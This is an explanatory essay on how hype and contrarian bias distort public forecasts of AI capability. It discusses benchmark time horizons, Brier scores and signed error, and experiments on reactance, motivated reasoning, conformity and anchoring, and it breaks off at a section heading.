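# How hype and anti-hype contrarianism distort public forecasts of AI capability

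## Hype, contrarianism and how a forecast of AI capability is scored

Researchers, company leaders, investors, journalists and academic critics publicly forecast what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do and when, and governments and firms make plans based on these forecasts. A capability forecast is a dated, checkable statement, such as "An AI system will score 90% on this mathematics test by December 2027." "AI will change everything" doesn't qualify, because it gives no date and is too vague to check.

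People who make public forecasts about AI can have incentives to say what appeals to their audience. A founder raising money gains from promising a lot, and a critic known for seeing through hype gains from being dismissive. Both camps tend to underestimate how hard it is to tell how much of the error in AI forecasts came from these incentives and how much was ordinary misjudgment.

AI systems are strong and improving fast. A report from the testing organization METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the best public models succeed about half the time at tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The writer Todd (2026) says in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had also solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026.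 AI systems still fail at some everyday professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

Hype means public claims that overstate what AI can do or how soon it will do it. A claim has to be judged against the evidence available when it was made, because judging it by the outcome would excuse lucky guesses. For example, a vendor who announces, with no test results, that a product will pass the bar exam by June has hyped the product even if it passes in May. The speaker's motive doesn't matter, since a sincere believer can overstate as easily as a salesman.

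Anti-hype contrarianism means rating AI capability lower because others are excited about it, rather than because of evidence about the system. A columnist who reasons that anything venture capitalists love must be a toy may be right about a given product, but that reasoning includes no evidence about what the product can do. Readers can often spot hype by comparing a claim with the evidence. Contrarianism is harder to prove because it depends on why someone holds a view, which readers usually cannot observe.

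A person who argues from evidence is engaged in neither hype nor contrarianism, however extreme the conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data to attack some of the most influential AI forecasts. Naam compares the length of task that benchmarks imply AI can complete with 80% reliability with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, and finds the implied lengths 33 and 41 times greater. The comparison is open to dispute, but it is about the systems. On the bullish side, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that by the end of the year AI would handle software tasks nearly five times as long as at the start. The forecast was a trend extrapolation, meaning it assumed that the rate of improvement METR had measured since 2019 would continue, and such a forecast can be wrong without being hype.

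### Capability, use and effect

Public debate conflates what an AI system can do, how widely people use it, and how it affects the economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organization RAND, treats these as separate stages that may arrive years apart. In its example, a researcher predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people) by 2030, an economist predicts no major effect on labor until 2045, and both may be right. The review also cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers that shows how far apart forecasts for different stages can be. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Part of that 69-year gap is the time between a machine being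 able to do a job and an employer handing the job over, and part probably comes from the wording of the questions.

The gaps vary in length. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains from electrifying American factories came two to four decades after the first adoption, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly distinguish between invention, innovation and diffusion. In a legal example from a review in Jotwell, building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting many law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion.

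The standard cautionary tale comes from radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, said that people should stop training radiologists because algorithms would soon read scans better than doctors. A decade later, *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reports that radiologists are still in demand, and *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. The Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, yet it has 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke, according to Prospect. Hinton's forecast about jobs failed, but hiring figures can't show whether software reads a given kind of scan better than a doctor, because AI may take over many tasks within a job without eliminating the job. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the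 Job Market Yet?* (2026) raises this possibility for work in general.

Todd's own forecasts were more accurate about AI's use and economic effects than about its mathematical ability. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The score was 94% by September, so Todd's forecast was too low, as most forecasters' were. AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, which was within Todd's stated range, though most forecasters had expected 4%. Todd was also right that GDP and employment would barely move. A critic who looked only at the economy would therefore consider Todd a sound judge of AI, while one who looked only at mathematics would consider Todd badly wrong.

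### Benchmarks and time horizons

FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Benchmarks are useful here mainly because they make forecasts checkable. But Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that systems score so near the top that the test no longer separates them. Test questions also leak into the data from which systems learn. Benchmark coverage is uneven as well. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the three measures that showed a speed-up were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. A forecaster can therefore be right about a benchmark and still mislead people about what it leaves out.

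In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), also of METR, proposed the time horizon as a more intuitive unit. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The procedure appears in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock, the AI system makes several attempts at the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

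p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t))

Here a reflects how strong the system is, and b reflects how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The system has a 50% chance of completing a task of length t when a − b ln t = 0, so its 50% horizon is e^(a/b). Its 80% horizon is e^((a − 1.39)/b), which is always shorter.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. AI agents usually work several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate applies across tasks of that length, not to each one. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who are closer to freelancers than to experienced employees. METR warns against interpreting even an eight-hour horizon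 as meaning that AI can automate all jobs.

Equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equally difficult to achieve, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A forecaster who extends the trend across that range should expect uneven progress.

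### Scoring a forecast

A forecast can be scored only once it is resolved, meaning that a known outcome has settled the question under rules fixed in advance. In January 2026, Cotra gave 24 hours as the median for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be under about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be over about 40. By March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the forecast median, which would make the forecast better than Cotra thought in March. But that figure comes from a new and harder set of tasks, so whether it counts depends on the rules for a change of test. Vaguer targets are harder to resolve. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasting platforms cannot resolve "reaching AGI" as it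 stands and have to substitute something narrower, which probably makes the predicted dates earlier.

The usual score for a probability is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Brier (1950) proposed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In its common modern form it is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. (Brier's own scale ran from 0 to 2, so for yes-or-no questions his figures are double the modern ones.)

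Suppose forecasters are asked whether an AI system will win a certain programming contest by the end of the year. One says 10%, another says 25%, and the system wins. The first forecaster scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and the second scores (0.25 − 1)² = 0.56. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, while 90% would have scored 0.01. Both doubters did badly, and the 10% forecaster did clearly worse, but a single result does not prove even that forecaster unreasonable, because events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten.

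Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is p but announces q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p. The incentive is small on any one question. A forecaster who believes 25% but says 10% to please a skeptical crowd raises the expected score from 0.1875 to 0.21, and luck can easily hide that difference until there are hundreds of questions. Brier thought that forecasters who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify it would soon find they were "fooling nobody but" themselves. In public debate, few people keep score, so such forecasters may never find this out.

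Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982) uses rain as an example. If a calibrated forecaster says 60% on many days, it rains on 60% of them. Calibration is desirable but fairly undemanding. In Brier's worked example, it rained on 3 occasions out of 10, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but of little help to anyone deciding when to carry an umbrella. That forecaster would score 0.21 on the modern scale. The actual forecasts, which separated wet occasions from dry ones, scored better, at about 0.10.

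Scores on different sets of questions cannot be compared directly. Yates imagines two doctors, one who scores 0.13 on patients of whom 10% are ill and another who scores 0.23 on patients of whom 45% are ill. The first doctor has the better (lower) score, but only the second did better than predicting the group's base rate of illness for every patient, which would have scored 0.09 in the first group and 0.2475 in the second. A commentator who forecasts only near-certainties can likewise get a good score without doing better than the base rate.

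The Brier score has a more serious defect for studying hype and contrarianism. It squares each error, so it doesn't show whether forecasts were too high or too low. Suppose ten questions ask whether AI will reach some milestone by a date, and five of the milestones arrive on time. A habitual doubter gives all ten a 20% chance, and a habitual enthusiast gives all ten 80%. Each misses by 0.8 on five questions and by 0.2 on the other five, so both get a Brier score of 0.34, even though the doubter underestimated progress overall and the enthusiast overestimated it.

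The remedy is to report the signed error as well, which shows the direction of the miss. It is the average forecast minus the share of events that happened, so the doubter's is −0.30 and the enthusiast's is +0.30. By the same subtraction, Todd's FrontierMath forecast was 62 points too slow by September. A positive sign must always mean that the forecast overestimated AI progress, so the sign has to be flipped for questions such as "Will the record still stand in 2027?", where "yes" means less progress.

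### What would count as distortion

The case for distortion starts with forecast errors that lean in one direction, but these prove little on their own because questions about AI are not independent. If overall progress is faster than expected, even an honest forecaster will underestimate it on nearly every question.

The errors should also lean in the direction that suits the speaker's interests or identity, with people who sell AI overestimating the pace of progress and people known for debunking it underestimating the pace. Even this pattern can arise innocently, because people who honestly expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company. The error must therefore also persist despite evidence that was available to the speaker at the time. One measure of the strength of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true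 than if it is false. A test result three times as probable under fast progress as under slow progress should move a forecaster from even odds to three to one in favor of fast progress. If someone sees several such results and doesn't change their forecast, and keeping it suits their reputation, there are real grounds for suspicion.

Todd's forecasts tended to be too slow, even though Todd had publicly argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. It counts in Todd's favor that the error ran against this reputation. Todd blames uncertainty about whether a recent speed-up would last, and not seeing that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025.

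No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Psychologists' experiments come closest to showing causes, because the experimenter decides who sees what. They have studied reactance (the urge to resist a message that seems to threaten one's freedom to decide), motivated skepticism (examining unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence), anchoring (the tendency for an estimate to drift toward a number one has just seen) and exponential growth bias (the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage). Only the first two bear on loyalties and resentments, since anchoring and exponential growth bias can produce errors in one direction even in people with no stake in the question. Most participants are not professional commentators and most of the topics are not AI, so applying the results to public forecasters always requires inference.

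Economic models of incentives can show when a forecaster would benefit from sounding more excited or more dismissive than they really are, but not whether any particular person did so. Pundits' records cover people who make public forecasts and have real reputations at stake. However, most of the remarks in those records have no dates or probabilities, and people remember the spectacular ones.

Tournaments and expert panels fix the questions and rules beforehand, so researchers can compute signed errors and compare participants with superforecasters, people with a proven record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. But rewarding accuracy may weaken the pressures toward hype and contrarianism, so finding no bias in a tournament is little evidence that forecasts on television are unbiased. Sarma and colleagues warn that people with stakes in AI companies may try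 to shape opinion by moving prediction market prices on thinly traded long-range questions. Forecasters' written reasons can show whether they weighed the test results or mainly the company that published them. But people often misjudge their own motives, and few will admit in writing that they chose a number to annoy enthusiasts.

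## Experiments on reactance and motivated skepticism

Reactance theory, which Jack Brehm published in 1966, is the psychological theory most obviously relevant to hype. Brehm assumed that people believe they are free to do certain things and hold certain opinions. When someone threatens one of these freedoms, people feel an urge to restore it.

*Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* (Reynolds-Tylus, 2019), a review, describes several ways people can act on the urge. The direct way is to do the opposite of what the message asks, which researchers call a boomerang effect. For example, a student who reads a stern warning about alcohol may drink more. Less direct ways include insulting the source, denying that there is a problem, or coming to like the forbidden option more. In forecasting, reactance causes error only if it changes the estimate, and someone who is sick of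 AI marketing can mock the founder without changing theirs.

The theory predicts more reactance when people value the threatened freedom more. According to *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026), people also resist more when they think a speaker intends to persuade them, and they react less to a controlling message if they already feel uncertain. A confident critic listening to a sales pitch is therefore more likely to show reactance than an undecided reader.

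### Pressure on an opinion

*Attitude Change from an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom* (Sensenig and Brehm, 1968) describes an early experiment on something close to contrarianism. After filling in a questionnaire, 99 women at Duke University learned that they would write short essays on five of its issues. The first essay was about whether the federal government should stop aiding church-run schools, and each student believed that another student would decide which side she had to argue on that essay. The experimenters gave each student a note, supposedly from the other student, which always named the side she already favored. In the control group, the note stated a preference and asked whether that was all right. For the remaining students, the note announced the decision. Half of them expected one such order, and half expected an order for every essay.

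Before writing, the students gave their opinion again on a 31-point scale. The control group had moved 1.37 points further toward the side they already favored. The students who expected one order had moved 0.27 points away from that side, which was not significantly different from the control group, and those who expected five orders had moved 4.17 points away. All three groups rated the supposed note-writer about equally likable and competent, so dislike of the note-writer probably doesn't explain the result. The students seem to have backed away from their own opinion because someone else tried to settle it for them. But each group had only about 30 students, the issue was a policy question with no right answer, and the notes contained no evidence to weigh.

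For decades researchers inferred reactance from its supposed effects, so any message that failed could count as an example of it. In 2005 Dillard and Shen tried to measure it directly in two experiments, one using messages that urged students to floss and the other using messages that urged them to limit their drinking. Some students read forceful versions and others read mild ones. They rated how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated the message made them, and wrote down their thoughts while reading it. Coders then counted the thoughts that argued against the message. Dillard and Shen compared four accounts of reactance: anger alone, counterarguing alone, both as separate processes, and both as a single blend. The blend fitted best in both experiments and fully accounted for the effect of forceful wording on the students' attitudes and intentions. Rains's 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies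 with 4,942 people also favored the blend.

The measure has a weakness that is a particular problem for studying hype. Other researchers found that poor arguments and personal insults produce the same mixture of anger and negative thoughts, and *The Intertwined Model of Reactance for Resistance and Persuasive Boomerang* confirmed this on another topic. A reader who gets annoyed by a badly argued claim about AI and picks it apart would score high on reactance, even though they object only to the quality of the argument.

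The effects are also small. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2026), a meta-analysis of 33 studies, puts the correlation between forceful language and reactance at 0.20, so wording accounts for about 4% of the variation in reactance. The correlation with persuasion was −0.23 for anger and −0.18 for negative thoughts. Multiplying the correlation between forceful wording and anger (0.21) by the correlation between anger and persuasion (−0.23) gives a rough estimate of −0.05 for the effect of forceful wording on persuasion through anger. This may overstate the effect, because people who reject a message for other reasons may also report being angry at it. In *Words that trigger*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) pooled 35 health studies with 10,658 people. The results broadly fit the theory but varied widely between studies. In *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, Petrova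 (2026) reports that the link from reactance to persuasion in the health studies analysis was consistent but fairly weak. Messages with more forceful features did not provoke a stronger reaction than messages with fewer.

Most of this research concerns health advice and commands, and very little of it concerns factual predictions. Typically, a message tells people they must stop doing something, and researchers measure whether they intend to comply. A forecast that AI will pass some test by 2028 doesn't order anyone to do anything, so applying these results to forecasts requires three assumptions. The first is that people experience the forecast as pressure, which is plausible when it comes with a warning to adopt AI now or lose your job, but much less plausible when it is a number in a table. The second is that annoyance changes people's estimates as well as their opinion of the speaker.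 The third is that a reaction measured within minutes can last through years of public argument.

People also resist persuasion for reasons other than reactance. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* distinguishes threats to freedom from reluctance to change and concern about deception. A reader who discounts a company's claims because the company profits from them is worried about deception, which is often sensible and is separate from reactance. Reactance can also reduce skepticism. If critics keep telling an engineer to stop falling for AI hype, the engineer could react by becoming more bullish.

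### Standing out and fitting in

Some people resist a majority because they want to be different. Imhoff and Erb (2009), in *What motivates nonconformity?*, ran three studies of this. In the first, people who scored high on a need-for-uniqueness questionnaire yielded less to a majority than people who scored low. Because that comparison could reflect other personality differences, the second study created the need artificially by giving participants made-up results from a personality test. Scientific American's *Embrace Your Inner Eccentric*, which Erb co-wrote, says half were told they had striking traits and half that they were simply normal. They then saw a chart showing that either 79% or 21% of respondents wanted to drop dining cars from German trains. Those told they were normal tended to side with the minority, whichever view that was, while those told they were unusual tended to side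 with the majority.

In the third study, some participants got another chance to feel unique before they gave their opinion, and the effect disappeared. This is good evidence that the wish to be different caused it, and it suggests that a person might be contrarian in one setting and not in another. But few people care much about dining cars, and no outcome could prove the participants wrong. A forecaster with a record to protect has more to lose by disagreeing for the sake of it, although a vague forecast removes much of that risk.

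Conformity is the counterpart to reactance and pushes people toward hype. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match lines by length after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people in Bern, each sitting among five actors. Participants gave the group's wrong answer 33% of the time. Paying them for correct answers reduced this to 25%. They also conformed 38% of the time when asked for their opinions on Swiss politics, such as whether trade unions should have more power.

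Forecasting AI is much harder than comparing lines, and the evidence on hard tasks is mixed. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment by Baron and colleagues, who asked 90 people to identify suspects they had seen. Paying for accuracy cut conformity by about half when the task was easy but raised it when the task was hard. In a different experiment, individual payments reduced conformity when people predicted stock prices. Following the majority on a hard question isn't necessarily a mistake, since other people may know something. A forecaster who raises an estimate because many competent people are more bullish may be learning from them or giving in to them, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

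Textbooks often overstate what Asch found. *Manufacturing Pessimism* reports that about 75% of participants went along at least once, but about 68% of the answers given under pressure were independent. Conformity also depended on unanimity. *Rethinking conformity and imitation* reports that people disagreed with a unanimous group two-thirds of the time, but did so 95% of the time when the majority was over 80% but not unanimous. The public debate about AI has well-known people on both sides, so people following it probably conform less than a third of the time. The rate may be closer to a third inside a company or university department where everyone agrees.

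Conformity and the wish to stand out can each push forecasts in either direction, depending on what most people around the forecaster believe. At an AI startup, conformity favors predictions of fast progress and the wish to stand out favors predictions of slow progress. In a department full of skeptics, these effects reverse. We therefore can't say much about how a conformist is likely to err without knowing whose approval they want.

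### Examining unwelcome evidence

Motivated skepticism differs from reactance because it affects how people treat the evidence itself. Kunda (1990) argued in *The case for motivated reasoning* that people reach the conclusions they want only to the extent that they can construct reasonable-looking justifications. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich described a double standard in which people ask whether they can believe a welcome claim but whether they must believe an unwelcome one.

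Ditto and Lopez (1992) showed that people ask for more evidence before accepting a conclusion they dislike. In one experiment, as described by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and quoted in Decision Science News, participants turned over cards with information about a student's intelligence. When they liked the student, they kept turning over cards in the hope of finding something good. When they disliked the student, they stopped after a few. In another experiment, participants who believed they were being tested for an enzyme deficiency put saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see whether it changed color. Some expected a change to mean that they were healthy, and others expected it to mean that they were ill. The strip was ordinary paper that never changed, and people waited longer when a change would have been good news. A critic who accepts the first report of an AI failure but wants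 three replications of a success behaves the same way, as does an enthusiast with the opposite habit.

In a well-known experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) surveyed 151 Stanford students about the death penalty and selected 48 with strong, consistent views, half for it and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. For each study in turn, the students read a short summary of the result and reported whether it had changed their minds. They then read about the study's methods and criticisms of it, rated its quality, and reported again.

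Both groups thought the study they agreed with was better. The researchers varied which method went with which conclusion, so a real difference in quality between the methods cannot explain this. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure online with 118 people and got very similar results. The table gives the average gap between each group's ratings of the two studies.

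| How much higher the group rated the study it agreed with | Lord, Ross and Lepper | Guess and Coppock |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters: how well conducted | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Supporters: how convincing | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Opponents: how well conducted | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Opponents: how convincing | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Lord, Ross and Lepper also concluded that mixed evidence drives people further apart, but this second conclusion has held up much less well. After reading all the evidence, supporters of the death penalty reported becoming 1.5 points more favorable to it on a scale from −8 to 8, and opponents reported becoming 1.7 points less favorable. These were the students' own reports of how their views had changed. Guess and Coppock note that no replication that instead compared attitudes before and after has found the two sides moving apart. The original experiment also had no control group. When Guess and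 Coppock randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against, both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, Kuhn and Lao (1996) found that moderate people sometimes, but not often, become extreme after reading mixed evidence.

In the 1979 data, students who had seen only the summary of a result moved toward it, even if they disliked it. Supporters of the death penalty who read that it doesn't deter murder reported becoming 0.7 points less favorable to it. After reading about the study's methods and flaws, they reported becoming 0.7 points more favorable than at the start. The criticism gave them reasons to reject the result. Every AI benchmark also has real flaws, so a reader who dislikes a score can always find a legitimate reason to dismiss it, and a fair reader needs to check whether the flaw is large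 enough to matter.

Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs and try harder to refute them. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, used real arguments from political organizations because they thought earlier materials had been too bland to provoke much bias. They ran two studies, with 126 and 136 political science students, on gun control and affirmative action. They repeatedly told the students to be fair, and said the students would have to explain the controversy to others.

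In one task, the students chose eight of 16 hidden arguments to read, each labeled with the organization that had made it. Students who knew a lot about politics chose arguments from their own side 70–75% of the time. Knowledgeable opponents of gun control, for example, read about six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side. In the other task, everyone read the same eight arguments, four on each side, and rated their strength. Knowledgeable students and those with strong views spent 25–50% longer on arguments they disagreed with. The thoughts the students listed about opposing arguments were almost all hostile.

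Taber and Lodge measured attitudes before and after each task rather than relying on people to report how their views had changed. They fitted a line that predicts each person's later attitude from the earlier one. A slope above 1 means that attitudes moved further apart. Among the most knowledgeable students who rated arguments about affirmative action, the slope was 1.27, so their views became about 27% more extreme. The least biased readers didn't become more extreme. However, some of the other slopes passed only a lenient test of statistical significance, and students as a whole spent only a second or two longer on opposing arguments.

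In Taber and Lodge's experiments, knowledgeable people showed the most bias, which is worrying because people who forecast AI in public usually know a lot about it. Expertise gives someone more objections to choose from. But Taber and Lodge didn't assign knowledge at random, and knowledgeable people may have good reasons for their firmer beliefs.

### Different starting beliefs can look like bias

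The main challenge to this research is that a reasonable person should judge evidence partly by what they already believe. If a thermometer in a living room reads 60°C, a sensible person would conclude that the thermometer is broken. Someone who rates a study lower because it contradicts much earlier evidence may be reasoning the same way and trying only to be accurate.

Suppose a new report states that an AI system can do a certain job. Two readers both think that there is an even chance that the report is sound. A sound report gets the answer right 90% of the time, and an unsound one is no better than a coin toss. The doubter starts with a 10% chance that the system can do the job, and the believer starts with 90%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives these results:

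- For the doubter, the chance that the report is sound falls from 50% to 26%, and the chance that the system can do the job rises from 10% to 21%.
- For the believer, the chance that the report is sound rises from 50% to 62%, and the chance that the system can do the job rises from 90% to 95%.

The two readers disagree sharply about the quality of the same report, as the students did in 1979, although neither has a stake in the answer. The doubter thinks the report is probably unsound but doubles the estimate anyway. A reader can therefore rate evidence harshly and still learn from it. An observer who saw only the ratings would probably mistake the doubter's harshness for motivated skepticism.

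Druckman and McGrath (2019) argued that most of the supposed evidence of motivated reasoning about climate change is equally consistent with people wanting accurate beliefs but trusting different sources. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) identified the flaw in the usual experimental design. Changing whether a conclusion suits a person's political party also changes whether it fits what the person already believed, so motive and prior belief vary together. In later work, the same three researchers measured prior beliefs and adjusted for them statistically. Political identity still affected reasoning. The effect of prior beliefs was stronger in people who were better at reasoning, but they found no evidence that the effect of political identity was. This weakens the conclusion that expertise makes people more partisan.

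The objection also applies to the saliva test. Most people have good reason to think they are healthy, so when a color change means good health, they should expect the paper to change and wait for it. The objection applies less well to the choice of reading. A person may reasonably trust their own side more, but reading six arguments from it and two from the other is a poor way to prepare a fair explanation of both. Taber and Lodge accept that people can reasonably give weight to opinions they have thought about carefully, especially when new information comes from political opponents, but they also point out that someone who interprets everything as support for what they already believe can no longer respond to the world.

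The economist Michael Thaler designed an experiment that removes the effect of prior belief. Participants first answer a factual question, for instance about crime or immigration, by giving a number that they think the true answer is equally likely to be above or below. They then receive a message that the true answer is above (or below) that number. The message comes from a source that either always tells the truth or always lies, and participants say how likely it is that the source is truthful.

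By their own account, the truth is above their number with a probability of 50%. A truthful source would therefore say "above" half the time, and so would a lying one. The likelihood ratio is

P("above" | truthful) / P("above" | lying) = 0.5 / 0.5 = 1,

so the message gives them no reason to trust the source more or less, whatever they believed beforehand. If people trust the source more when the message suits their politics, prior belief can't explain it. In *The Fake News Effect* (2024), Thaler found this on a range of topics, including climate change, gun laws and racial discrimination. Motivated reasoning is therefore real, even though much of the older evidence for it is ambiguous. The same design could test AI forecasters. An experimenter would ask for a median forecast of a benchmark score that has been settled but not yet published, tell the forecaster that it was too low or too high,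 and ask how far they trust the source.

### When corrections are supposed to backfire

Later experiments cast doubt on the claim, often made in popular accounts, that facts make stubborn people more stubborn. The claim comes largely from an experiment by Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in which conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it had them. Wood and Porter (2019) tested for this backfire effect on 52 issues, in five experiments with more than 10,100 people, and found that people generally moved toward the facts. Guess and Coppock found no backlash in three more experiments, two with online workers and one with a nationally representative sample.

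These results are compatible with the boomerang effects in research on reactance because the newer experiments gave people evidence without orders, whereas Sensenig and Brehm's notes only gave orders. Public claims about AI often combine the two, as when a real test result comes with a warning that anyone who doubts it will be left behind. Based on these experiments, the test result should raise a doubter's estimate and the warning may lower it slightly.

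Good evidence of progress is therefore unlikely to make skeptics expect less progress. If they are biased, it is more likely that they update too little. Experiments on belief also miss some of what happens in public, where a critic can privately accept a new result but keep the same public verdict, for example by changing the test after AI passes it.

### Wishful thinking

Enthusiasts may have their own bias toward expecting what they hope for. Krizan and Windschitl (2007) reviewed the experiments on this and found less support than the idea's popularity suggests. The clearest results came from a card game in which people guess whether the next card will be marked. They guess "marked" more often when a marked card would win them money. There was much less evidence of bias when people stated a probability instead. In later experiments, Windschitl and colleagues (2010) attributed much of the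 effect to guessing. People who must answer yes or no with little evidence may as well choose the answer they like.

A founder who declares that AI will cure a disease by 2030 is giving a yes-or-no answer to a very uncertain question. In the laboratory, wishes influenced this kind of answer the most. Asking the founder for a probability instead might remove some of the optimism without changing what the founder believes.

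Stronger evidence comes from Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), who asked American football fans to predict results every week of a season. The fans were too optimistic about their favorite teams, and they were as optimistic after four months as after four weeks, even though they earned money for accuracy and saw the results every week. This resembles public forecasting more closely than a card game does, because the fans had lasting loyalties and made repeated predictions about real events. It suggests that feedback alone may not correct an enthusiast's optimism.

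But pleasantness alone seems to have little effect on whether people trust news. Thaler used the same design with more than 1,500 people, on subjects such as cancer survival and infant mortality, where almost everyone hopes for the same answer. People trusted good news no more than bad news, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an effect even a third as large as the one for politics. If these findings are right, hoping that AI will cure diseases should distort a forecast less than belonging to a company or a movement whose reputation depends on it. The same would apply to skeptics, who may be loyal to a profession or to their own earlier writing.

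### Judging what AI has made

Four studies by Millet and colleagues (2023), with 1,708 participants, bear more closely on beliefs about AI's abilities. Participants judged artworks labeled as made by either a person or an AI. They found the same work less creative, and felt less awe at it, when it was labeled as made by an AI. The difference was greater among people who believed that only humans can be creative. Millet and colleagues interpret this as a defense of the belief that humans are special.

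The participants marked down a finished work in front of them because of who had supposedly made it, which is close to what anti-hype contrarians do. The Bayesian objection still applies, though, because someone who sincerely believes that machines only copy would expect an AI picture to be less original and could judge it accordingly without feeling threatened. The experiment also doesn't show what the participants would have predicted about next year's systems, since a person can dislike AI art and still expect AI to become very good at making it.

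## Experiments on anchoring and on misjudged growth

Anchoring and exponential growth bias don't depend on loyalty, grudges or hope. To the extent that these ordinary errors can account for forecasts that underestimated the pace of AI progress, there is less reason to attribute those forecasts to social pressure.

### Estimates drift toward a number people have just seen

Tversky and Kahneman (1974) described the best-known anchoring experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They rigged a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100 to stop at 10 or 65, and spun it in front of each participant. Participants said whether the percentage of UN members that were African countries was above or below the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. According to *Anchoring and Adjustment*, the median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. The number had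 no bearing on UN membership, so participants should have ignored it. Paying them for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

In 1995 Jacowitz and Kahneman proposed measuring the anchor's pull by dividing the difference between the two groups' median estimates by the difference between the two anchors. For the wheel this gives (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36. A score of 0 means people ignored the anchor, and a score of 1 means their estimates moved one for one with it.

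Anchoring replicates well. In the Many Labs project, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated 13 psychological findings with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Ten, including anchoring, replicated consistently. By comparison, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that replications succeeded for 151 of 274 published claims, or 55%. But Yarkoni (2013), in *what we can and cant learn from the many labs replication project*, pointed out that the organizers had chosen several effects, including anchoring, because other researchers had already replicated them many times. If anchoring had failed to replicate, most psychologists would probably have blamed the project's methods.

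Many Labs used four questions from Jacowitz and Kahneman's experiment instead of the wheel: the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born each day in the United States. Before giving each estimate, participants received a number that was far too high or far too low, presented as information. They could reasonably have taken it as a hint, since people don't usually mention a figure for no reason. The replications are therefore strong evidence that numbers presented as information affect estimates, but weaker evidence that obviously random numbers do. Most of the numbers that AI forecasters see are presented as information.

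### Why anchors work, and whether experts resist them

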